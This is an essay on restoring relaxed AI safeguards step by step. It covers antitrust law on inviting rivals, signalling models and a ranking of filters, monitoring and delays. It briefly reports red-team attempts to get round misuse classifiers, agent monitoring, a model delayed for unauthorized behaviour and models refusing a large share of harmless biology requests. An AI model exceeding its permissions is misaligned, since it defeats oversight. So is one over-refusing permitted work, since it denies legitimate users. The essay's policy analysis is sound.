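> **11 January 2027.** In June 2026 we stopped running our biological misuse filter on requests from business customers. From 1 March 2027 we will run it on every request to every model we offer, including requests from our own staff. We will keep it running until at least 31 August 2027, whatever other companies do. If a fault stops it for more than 24 hours, we will say so publicly within two days. On the first working day of each month we will publish the share of requests the filter checked and the share it blocked. An outside laboratory will try to get round it and will publish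 its results without needing our approval. This is the first in a series of steps to restore safeguards we have relaxed. By 31 July we will announce whether we are extending it and what we will do next. Our decision will depend on what we have learned and on what others have done. We invite every developer of advanced AI to take a step of its own choosing.

Readers need the first sentence to tell whether the company is restoring a safeguard or advertising one it had all along. A press office would want to cut that sentence because it is the most embarrassing one for the company. The seven weeks between announcement and start give rivals time to understand the step and the outside laboratory time to prepare.

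The step lasts a fixed six months, whereas Kennedy pledged not to test in the atmosphere for as long as other states held back. His pledge worked because everyone would have known if one of them had tested. Outsiders usually can't see whether a rival's filter is on. A promise that lapsed when a rival loosened its safeguards would be another competitor-conditional clause, and a false rumour could end it. The fixed term avoids this and limits how much the company gives up. The company can let the step expire on 31 August without breaking its word, and will tell everyone a month earlier whether it will do so.

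The invitation leaves the form of any response open, as Osgood wanted. An American lawyer would probably delete both the invitation and the words about "what others have done".

### Invitations to rivals in American competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", such as a deal between competitors to fix prices or cut output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A developer that restores a safeguard alone has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. The risk comes from inviting competitors to do something similar.

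If every rival ignores the invitation, there is still no agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broader law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and the commission has long used it against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. Its 2022 policy statement on Section 5 lists such invitations as a possible violation.

One of its cases looks uncomfortably like GRIT. Valassis and News America, the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers, were in a price war. On a call with investors in 2004, the head of Valassis said that it would stop pursuing its rival's customers and raise its prices. He added that Valassis would watch how News America responded and return to its old strategy if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. As in GRIT, the first step was unilateral and public, and the next depended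 on the rival's response. The FTC alleged that Valassis had no legitimate business reason to reveal so much detail, and the company settled in 2006.

Other cases involved limits on output, which are closer to a slowdown in AI. Stone Container, a maker of cardboard materials, settled with the FTC in 1998 over an alleged plan to invite rivals to raise prices together by telling them it would idle its mills and buy their surplus stock. In 2024 the commission accused Scott Sheffield, the former head of an oil company, of using public statements and private messages to encourage producers to limit output. It barred Sheffield from Exxon's board, but set that order aside in July 2025 after the commission's leadership changed.

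These cases are weaker precedents than they may seem. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and all the cases concerned ordinary commercial gain. Valassis told investors things that only its rival needed to know, whereas customers, regulators and the public all have good reasons to want to know whether an AI company is running a biological misuse filter. An announcement like the specimen is probably very different from anything the FTC has pursued, at least if it leaves out prices, release dates and threats to retaliate.

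If a rival does respond, the legal risk may grow. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. They largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an unlawful conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even if they never agreed on it beforehand. Later decisions give companies some protection. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) held that parallel behaviour is not enough by itself, and that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. But plaintiffs would cite a public invitation followed by public acceptances as such a fact.

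On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The subscribers say the exchange was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which employees of several companies acknowledged competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

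The same plaintiffs accept that each company may decide individually to slow down for the sake of safety. This helps the first step in GRIT more than the second, because if the initiator openly enlarges its steps each time a rival reciprocates, every successful round adds to the evidence of an agreement. The initiator would run less legal risk if it chose its next step on grounds it could defend without mentioning competitors, such as the results of its own tests, but its rivals would then have less reason to think their response mattered.

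A safety motive may not help developers much in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense because it amounted to an argument against competition itself. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) concludes that public-safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. It adds that if companies coordinated to limit the first release of their models, courts might treat this as a restriction of output and condemn it per se.

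The legal risk therefore depends on the kind of safeguard. A filter changes a product's quality but doesn't limit how much of it the company can sell. A longer testing period delays the product, and a pause in training looks most like a cut in output. Developers that want rivals to reciprocate have a legal reason to begin with filters and monitoring, whatever they think of the merits of a pause.

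### Guidance and a proposed exemption

In late 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidance on working with competitors, partly because they considered its methods outdated and thought it failed to address technologies such as AI. They advised businesses to read the statutes and case law instead, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a joint inquiry with the FTC into possible new guidance, and the FTC (2026) later extended the comment deadline to 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which promotes free markets, asked in its comment for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. Just Security noted that the agencies had issued none by August.

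The antitrust agencies could answer individual companies in the meantime. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department currently intends to challenge them. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both procedures often take months. That delay is a serious problem for engineers who have just found a security flaw, but much less of one for an initiator planning steps over a year or two. The larger weakness is that a favourable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state authorities from suing. The lawyer Evan Miller, who is more optimistic than many in the debate, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave companies more room for collective safety work than talk of a waiver suggests.

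In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from competition law. Companies could share information about serious AI risks and help each other deal with them, including the risks that AI helps people make weapons or that humans lose control of a system. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce such risks. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a restriction that was likely to increase those risks overall.

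The bill fits negotiated agreements better than it fits GRIT. Its clause on delays and limits covers "2 or more" entities that coordinate or enter into agreements. An initiator whose invitation goes unanswered is only one entity, so on a literal reading the clause might protect an accepted invitation but leave an unanswered one exposed to Section 5. The notice requirement is also a poor fit, because companies have to specify the restriction in advance, whereas Osgood wanted each rival to choose its own response. A rival could perhaps file a notice before it reciprocated, but the exchange would then look much like a negotiation.

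The bill's prospects are uncertain. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Bob Latta, contains a similar exemption that also covers coordinated delays. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also wary. Speaking for himself, Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because together these could shield them from new competitors. The headline of Law360's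 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* conveys the same suspicion.

Ferguson has a point. A group of leading companies that agreed on expensive safeguards could make it hard for smaller rivals to compete, and industries have passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures before. One of the antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, raised this concern. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. An initiator that restores its own safeguard at its own expense gives much less cause for suspicion than companies that ask permission to restrain themselves jointly.

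OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. For a unilateral step, that seems right. The developer in the specimen could keep the date, the duration and the monthly figures, and delete the clause that makes its next step depend on others. It could then replace the invitation with something like this:

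> We have not discussed this step with any competitor. We ask Congress and the states to consider requiring the same filter of every developer, including us.

American law generally protects companies that petition the government, even for rules that would bind their competitors, and the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they do not object to such requests. Rivals would still read the announcement, but they would have to infer that a response was welcome. This weakens a method that depends on making the initiator's intentions plain.

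## How small a first step can be and still prove something

If a developer's lawyers have deleted the open invitation to reciprocate, the developer relies more on the step itself to show rivals what it intends. But a developer that intends to keep racing also gives up little by taking the small early steps Osgood wanted, so it could take or match one just to lure others into a larger risk.

A costly signal is an action that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal need not be costly for an honest sender. The ideal first step would therefore do little harm to a conditional cooperator and a lot to a racer. Yoder doubts that such steps are common between states. Cutting forces, for example, weakens a peaceful state against everyone, so peaceful states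 hesitate to cut much, and a hostile state can then appear peaceful by cutting just as little.

### Restoring a tenth first

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is considering whether to restore all the safeguards it has loosened. It would gain 100 if its rival followed and lose 60 if the rival did not. It estimates a 0.3 chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator and a 0.7 chance that it is a racer. The expected value of restoring everything at once is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so the developer would do better to leave its safeguards as they are.

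Suppose instead that the developer restores a tenth of the safeguards first, and restores the rest only if the rival matches that step. The first step gains the developer 10 if the rival matches it and loses 6 if not. A conditional cooperator always matches. A racer matches the small step with probability *q* = 0.2 but does not match the large one.

| Rival | Probability | First tenth | Remaining nine tenths | Total |
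|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 0.30 | +10 | +90 | +100 |
| Racer that imitates | 0.14 | +10 | −54 | −44 |
| Racer that ignores the step | 0.56 | −6 | not taken | −6 |

The staged plan is worth about +20.5. Most of the improvement comes from the bottom row, the most likely of the three, where the developer now loses 6 instead of 60. A match raises the chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68. The second step is worthwhile if that chance is above 54 / (90 + 54) = 0.375.

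For other values of *q*, the share of racers who would imitate the small step, the plan is worth 25.8 − 26.6*q*. If *q* is one half, the plan is worth 12.5, and a match raises the chance that the rival is not a racer only to 0.46. If *q* is about 0.71, the plan is worth 6.8, and a match leaves that chance at exactly 0.375. If *q* is any higher, the developer should stop after the first tenth even if the rival matches it.

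Stopping there makes the plan worth 11.2*q* − 1.2, which rises with *q* and reaches 10 when every racer imitates. It rises because both companies restore a tenth of their safeguards when the rival matches the small step, even if every rival would match it and the match therefore proves nothing about anyone's intentions.

### Kydd's two limits

So far *q* is an assumption. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model in which it depends on what racers have to gain. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He used the model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

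Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the later version from Kydd's 2005 book. Two players interact over two rounds. Each is either a racer or a conditional cooperator with stag hunt preferences, and knows only its own type. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to hold back, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second.

In the second round, a conditional cooperator gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if it exploits the other's restraint. For a racer, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets −1 if it alone holds back and 0 if neither does. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by *a*, the size of the first round relative to the second. Let *p* be the chance that the other player is a conditional cooperator.

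Holding back in the first round always lowers a racer's payoff by *a*. The racer gets *a* instead of 2*a* if the other player also holds back, and −*a* instead of 0 if the other doesn't. But holding back lets the racer exploit a trusting partner in the second round, which adds 2*p* on average. The racer will therefore imitate unless *a* is at least 2*p*.

A conditional cooperator that holds back gains *a* + 2 if its partner is the same type, because it does better in the first round and secures cooperation in the second. It loses *a* if the partner is a racer. Holding back is worth the risk if *a* is at most 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*), or for any *a* if *p* is at least one half.

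Between these two limits, only conditional cooperators hold back in the first round, so a developer that holds back proves it is one. With *p* = 0.3, the limits are 0.6 and 1.5, so the first round should make up between 38% and 60% of the total stakes. With *p* = 0.1, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25, so it should make up between 17% and 20%.

The upper limit is above the lower one however small *p* is. Kydd concluded from this that two states that want only security can always find a way to reassure each other, no matter how mistrustful they are at the start. The mathematics is right, but the gap between the limits shrinks roughly with the square of *p*. A developer that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its rival is a conditional cooperator would have to choose a step between 17% and 20% of full restoration, and nobody can measure safeguards that precisely. The developer would also be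 guessing at the payoffs, so it wouldn't know where the gap was.

By these results, a first step of one tenth is too small. It makes the first round only 0.11 times as large as the second, far below the lower limit of 0.6, so some racers imitate. If the developer always took the second step after a match, every patient racer would imitate by matching the first step, giving up a small advantage now for one nine times as large later. Racers would have no reason to imitate if the developer never took the second step. In equilibrium, a match leaves the developer indifferent about going on, which in the example happens at *q* ≈ 0.71. The plan is then worth 6.8 rather than 20.5.

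A larger first step might well be better. If a 38% step were enough to deter every racer in the example, the developer would risk about 23 points on it instead of 6, but would still gain about 14 points on average (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.38 × 60).

A *q* as low as 0.2 is plausible only if many racers are impatient, doubt that the second step will come, or can't persuade their own staff to hold back even briefly. Some real companies may be like that, but an initiator shouldn't count on its rivals being among them.

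Kydd's model also has a solution in which both players defect in both rounds, whatever the stakes. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better, but it may be realistic for two developers stuck with loose safeguards.

### What size worked in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random, gave each the payoffs of a conditional cooperator or a racer, and told them the chance that their partner was a conditional cooperator (a third, a half or two thirds). The first round was between 0.2 and 2 times as large as the second. After the first round, the players guessed their partner's type for a small reward.

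Racers imitated conditional cooperators most often when the first round had low stakes, as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, conditional cooperators made up less than 60% of the players who held back, compared with nearly 85% at the highest stakes. But far fewer conditional cooperators risked holding back at the highest stakes. Pairs of conditional cooperators therefore did best at intermediate stakes.

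These pairs still did much worse than the model predicts, which is that they should always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their best cooperation rate was just over 40%, with a first round 0.6 times as large as the second. Even with a two-thirds chance of a good partner, the rate peaked at 54%. Low trust was a much bigger obstacle for real people than it is in Kydd's theory. When the chance of a good partner was only a third, pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at middling stakes.

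Many of the failures came from excessive suspicion. When conditional cooperators would have earned more on average by holding back, 43% of them defected. Those defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the players who held back.

This matters for the worked example, which assumes that a conditional cooperator always matches the first step. If 43% of them fail to match it, the plan's value falls from 20.5 to about 6.7, even with *q* at 0.2. The true loss may be smaller, because the students chose without seeing their partner's move, whereas a developer would be responding to a step its rival had already taken. Companies also have more time to think than the students did, though they may be no less suspicious.

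Older experiments had a similar result about size. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how a fixed total stake was split between the rounds. They did not assign player types, relying instead on the fact that some people like to cooperate when they expect others to. Players jointly earned the most when the second round was one and a half to two times as large as the first. When the first round was smaller, more people cooperated at the start, but their cooperation was a weaker sign of what they would do next.

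Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, then let the players propose the split themselves, with the computer picking one of the two proposals. The players moved towards roughly the same split, and they earned more than players did when the experimenters imposed it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a partner may learn something from the choice of a sensible start itself, though they leave the question open. If they are right, this would help an initiator in GRIT, who openly chooses the size of the step.

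In both sets of experiments, the best first round was between a third and two fifths of the total. These were two-round games between strangers for small sums, so the exact figure means little for AI developers. But the results do suggest that a first step of a tenth is too small if the second step covers all the rest.

### More steps, and slower ones

A racer that imitates the first tenth and then defects costs the developer 44 in the example. The obvious remedy is to divide the remaining nine tenths. Suppose that the developer restores 10% of its safeguards, then 20%, 30% and 40%, and stops as soon as the rival fails to match. Its result depends on when a racer defects:

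| Step the racer fails to match | Gained from earlier steps | Lost on this step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 20% | +10 | −12 | −2 |
| 30% | +30 | −18 | +12 |
| 40% | +60 | −24 | +36 |

The worst result is now −6, and a racer that waits until the end to defect leaves the developer better off than if the developer had never started. This assumes that the developer keeps what it gained from the matched steps. If a late defection undid those gains, the losses on the later steps would be 12, 18 and 24, still much smaller than a loss of 54 on a single step.

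So more steps limit the damage, but they don't make racers reveal themselves any sooner and may even delay it. The economist Joel Watson studied this problem in a series of models of partnerships whose stakes change over time. In the first, *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), both partners are uncertain about each other and set the stakes together.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use a simpler model. In each period, one player sets the level of trust, from 0 to 1. The other either cooperates, which continues the relationship, or betrays, which ends it. Good partners prefer to cooperate forever, while bad ones eventually betray and differ in how much they gain from doing so.

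If the level of cooperation rises too quickly, bad partners wait to betray because they will gain more later. Suppose a betrayal is worth *x* periods of cooperation at the same level, and the partner discounts the future by *r* per period. When periods are short, that partner is willing to betray now rather than later only if the level grows by no more than *r* − 1/*x* per period. For a partner that discounts by 10% a month and values a betrayal at 30 months of cooperation, the limit is about 6.7% a month, so the level would take around ten months to double. For milder racers, whose *x* is lower, growth must be slower still.

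Osgood's initiator, who adds a full unit each time the rival responds, may move much too fast. The plan of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is certainly too fast, unless the steps are many months apart or the racer is in a great hurry. A patient racer would match the first three steps.

Hua and Watson also derive a starting level. If a betrayal harms the trusting player by as much as one period of full cooperation is worth, the level is *p*^(1 + *r*), or about 0.27 when *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1. If the harm equals the value of *c* such periods, their equations give *p*^(1 + *rc*). With *c* = 10, the developer should start at 0.09, close to the tenth in the example. A small first step is therefore much easier to defend as the start of a long, gradual series than as the first half of a two-step plan.

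The climb can be very slow. In one of Hua and Watson's cases, where a third of potential partners are good, their formula gives a starting level of 0.30 and about 83 periods to reach full trust. When only a fifth are good, the starting level falls to 0.17 and the climb takes about 149 periods. Part of the delay comes from partners who are only slightly bad and take a long time to reveal it. AI developers release new models every few months, and few would wait that long.

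A binding timetable would reveal racers sooner. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson found that good and bad partners separate quickly if the two sides can commit to a path in advance. Hua and Watson give an example in which every bad partner betrays in the first period, because the level will not reach its maximum until the thirtieth and none wants to wait.

After that first period, the trusting player knows it has a good partner and has no reason to put up with 28 more periods of caution, so it will want to jump straight to full trust. A bad partner that foresees this will cooperate once, then betray the other player once it has full trust. The slow timetable works only if everyone believes that the initiator will stick to it even after the rival has behaved well.

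This is awkward for GRIT, in which each response brings a larger step. A developer that published a slow timetable and refused to speed up, however well its rival behaved, would learn more each time the rival matched a step but would give the rival less reason to respond. It would also delay restoring safeguards that everyone by then agreed were worth having.

### Raising the stakes without knowing the rival

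In *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, the biologists Roberts and Sherratt (1998) wanted to explain how cooperation could evolve among unrelated animals that can help each other a little or a lot. Under their "raise-the-stakes" strategy, an individual starts with a minimal investment in its partner. It invests slightly more next time only if the partner has matched or exceeded what it gave.

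Simulations tested raise-the-stakes against several other strategies, including ones that cheat, over repeated encounters. It could spread through a population of individuals that never help, and cheats could not effectively exploit it.

The strategy is close to Osgood's rule that steps should grow only after the other side responds. The strategy requires no estimate of *p* and no theory about the partner's motives. If the partner cheats, an individual that raises its investment slowly can lose only a little more than it has already risked, and by then it has usually benefited from several good rounds. The table with four steps shows the same effect.

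The simulated animals followed fixed rules, though, and none planned to match its partner until a decisive moment and then cheat. They also met many times, and being cheated once did not permanently weaken them. Those assumptions fit two birds that groom each other better than two companies that each think the next model could decide the race.

A strategy that rewards every matching step also encourages hostile rivals to imitate cooperative ones. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) uses a formal model, illustrated with British foreign policy before the First World War, to show that a strictly reciprocal state gives hostile rivals strong reasons to cooperate, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of their intentions. A less reciprocal state would get more honest signals but lose the short-term cooperation of hostile states.

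For AI safeguards, the short-term cooperation may matter more than what it reveals about the rival's intentions. If a racer runs a real misuse filter for a year to deceive its rival, the filter still guards against misuse during that year. The deception becomes harmful only when the initiator relies on it to take a much larger risk. An initiator could therefore treat each matched step as a gain in itself and be slow to conclude that the rival can be trusted.

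### A growing lead, a known end, and other people's losses

The example assumes that the developer loses a fixed amount when a step goes unanswered, but in AI a lead may compound. If compounding multiplied every loss in the example by the same factor, the staged plan would still break even at *q* = 0.2 with losses about 2.9 times as large. But compounding also gives racers a stronger reason to imitate, which adds to the effect of the larger losses.

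Yoder describes the second effect among states. A hostile state that is growing stronger does best to behave well until it no longer has to, so others learn little from its good behaviour. In the early 2000s, China had shown few signs of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers argued that it would have acted the same way while it was weak even if it did want to. A developer should likewise learn less when a rival that is catching up fast matches its step than when the rival is already ahead and could safely ignore the step.

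The example also ignores timing. If both companies know which step will be the last, a racer will defect on that step because it has no later opportunity to wait for. The initiator can prepare for this by keeping the last step small, but the date that matters in a race may be the release of a decisive model rather than the end of the initiator's plan. A racer that knows this date can match every step until just before it. A racer that thinks the race could end at any moment has little patience for matching steps and is more likely to ignore even a small one, which can make it easier to identify.

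The 100 and the −60 are only the developer's own gains and losses. They exclude harm to the people outside the company whom a loosely guarded model could hurt, and those people bear most of the harm from a slow plan. While the developer tests its rival with a tenth of its safeguards, the other nine tenths are still missing. Restoring everything at once gives the developer an expected loss of 12 points. If its safeguards alone would spare outsiders more than 12 points' worth of harm, restoring them all immediately would be better for society than doing nothing, despite the developer's expected loss. To compare that with the staged plan, a regulator would have to estimate how much harm could happen during the months of testing, which the developer has little reason to do on its own.

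## Which AI safeguards to restore first

A developer has to choose a particular filter, test or delay to restore, rather than "10% of its safeguards" in general. These safeguards differ in how much they burden the developer and how easily outsiders can check them. A misuse filter costs little, and anyone with an account can probe it. Postponing a training run may set the developer back by months, and from outside it looks much like a shortage of chips. Nobody seems to have ranked AI safeguards by Osgood's rules, so any ranking is a matter of judgement, though recent cost figures leave less room for disagreement.

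### Five criteria

Osgood's security rules limit what an initiator can lose to a rival that doesn't respond, so the first question about a safeguard is how much a developer would lose by restoring it if rivals didn't follow. The developer may give up computing power, customers or time. Only this case matters here, because a burden shared by every developer leaves their relative positions about the same.

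Under Osgood's rules on announcement and verification, the first safeguards restored should be visible to rivals. A rival will discount a step it knows about only from a press release, so the best early steps are those it can observe in the product itself.

The third criterion is how soon the developer can undo the step. In the exchange of 1963, neither side gave up anything that would rule out any of its later options, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. A developer that can stop a step quickly cannot always recover what it gave up. A company can switch off a filter in an afternoon and immediately regain the computing power. It can restart a postponed training run just as quickly, but it cannot recover the weeks it lost.

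The fourth criterion is how much risk the step removes even if nobody follows. It has little counterpart in Osgood, whose small steps were valuable mainly because they might lead the other side to reciprocate. A misuse filter, by contrast, stops some misuse even if no rival copies it.

The last criterion is how hard a step is to fake. A company can announce a filter and run it on only half its traffic, but outside testers can catch this. It can also run a real filter to appear cooperative while it prepares to race, and only a step that would set back a racing company reveals that motive.

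These criteria conflict, because the steps that require little sacrifice and are easy to undo are also the easiest for a racer to copy. A sensible order therefore starts with steps worth taking for their own sake and leaves the revealing ones until the initiator knows more about its rival.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five similar tests for government measures. For example, a measure should impose little burden even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious developers. No unilateral step can fully pass the second of these tests, because the cautious developer accepts a disadvantage first. The test is still useful for limiting how much disadvantage that developer should accept before others do the same.

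### What the safeguards cost

Filters now need much less computation. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The newer version adds about 1%. It first reads the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. It then sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier that uses more computation.

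*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this system on a month of real traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the old one. Some of the flagged requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so it would block even fewer harmless ones. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious way around it.

A company that dropped its filter when filters cost 23.7% could thus restore a stronger one for roughly a twentieth of the price. Anthropic has also published its method, which makes it cheaper for rivals to follow. The price may fall further. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a chip for small models, argues that a small model trained for one narrow job, such as sorting messages into fixed categories, can match a far larger general one at a fraction of the cost. (The paper has a chip to promote, but the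 argument doesn't depend on it.)

Averages hide the customers who suffer most. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models judge whether biological sequences were hazardous, and counted how often they refused to engage at all:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

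A biologist whose harmless requests are refused more than a third of the time has good reason to try another company's model. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but about a sixth as many harmless sequences, so a developer could avoid many of these refusals by distinguishing dangerous sequences from harmless ones more accurately.

Monitoring AI agents is more burdensome than filtering conversations. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds 20% overhead, but this varies widely between workloads and excludes interruptions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

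Stronger security can delay research for weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then cleared the workloads one by one. In mid-August, it still had not cleared a significant number of the workloads involving Astra, its most capable model at the time. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place.

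The main downsides of reports and outside reviews are staff time and embarrassment. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial stake in the company must see a nearly complete text. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Publication could also reveal commercial secrets, but Fist and colleagues think this risk is manageable because most leading companies probably already know the industry's general technical metrics.

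The cost of longer testing depends on what the tests find and whether the company acts on it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behaviour. A staged release loses fewer sales than a full delay, because some customers get the model at once. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A developer could stagger access in the same way voluntarily, without a government request.

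### The price of a month

A developer can delay some steps without falling behind its rivals. A company that postpones a release loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model. If it withholds the model from its own researchers, it loses the extra work they would have done with it. If it postpones training, everything that depends on the new model is delayed too.

Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a rival that keeps working gains about 5% in software and 7% in cybersecurity during a two-week pause. It gains 10% and 15% in one month, and 35% and 52% in three. These are upper estimates for a partial pause like OpenAI's in August, because the company continued smaller training runs.

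Whether a month's delay matters depends on how close the rival is. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The gap between the two best models shrank from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024, and the gap between the first and the tenth fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year. Rating gaps don't convert neatly into time, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Closed models near the top were probably closer to each other than that, so a month's delay could change their order.

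Rankings of this kind cover only the models that companies have shown to outsiders, and a developer may have a much stronger one in testing. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival developers to adopt perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. If every company published this figure for its newest internal model, an initiator would have a better idea of how many weeks it could safely give up, but a racer would also learn when a sprint might win.

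### Eight safeguards compared

The ratings below are rough, and they assume a developer whose closest rival is a month or two behind.

| Safeguard | Cost if unanswered | Visibility to rivals | How soon it can be undone | Risk reduced alone | Difficulty of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evaluations and risk reports | Low | High | At the next report | Low | Low: a company can choose flattering tests |
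| Admitting outside evaluators | Low to medium | Medium, through what they publish | Weeks | Medium | High, if they can publish freely |
| Restoring misuse filters | Low, but higher in biology | High: rivals can send test requests | Hours | High | Medium: some customers may be exempt |
| Longer testing before release | Medium | Low | At the next release | Medium | Low: idle weeks look like testing |
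| Staged release | Medium | High: customers know if they have access | Days | Medium | High |
| Stronger protection of weights | High | Low | Months | High | Medium |
| Waiting period before use in AI research | High | Very low | Hours, but lost time stays lost | Medium | Low |
| Delay to a training run | Very high | Low | Hours, but lost time stays lost | Medium | Low: the run may have been late anyway |

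Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because one bad rating can rule a step out. A waiting period before a model helps with AI research might reduce risk substantially, but it would be nearly useless as a first step because no rival could tell whether it was happening. Outside evaluators have a middling score in most columns but still belong early in any plan, because once they are inside a developer they can confirm waiting periods and training delays, which are otherwise easy to fake.

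Long testing periods also score worse in the table than their supporters might expect. A company can improve the score by announcing the start date and letting outsiders run some of the tests, which makes a private delay similar to a visit from evaluators.

### A ladder for two developers

Suppose that developers A and B lead the field, a month or two apart, and both have loosened their safeguards. A moves first.

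1. **A publishes its test results and a risk report on its newest model, including a list of the safeguards it has dropped.** The best answer would be a comparable report from B that admits something unflattering. A can take the second step even without an answer, because the second step risks only slightly more.
2. **A restores its misuse filter on every product.** It goes on if B strengthens a protection of its own and independent testers find B's models harder to misuse than before.
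3. **A gives outside evaluators four weeks with its next model before release and lets them publish what they find.** It goes on if B gives some outside group enough access, and enough freedom to publish, to embarrass it.
4. **A releases the model after that to vetted customers a month before everyone else.** It goes on if B limits or postpones a release of its own at a moment when it could have taken customers from A by going ahead.
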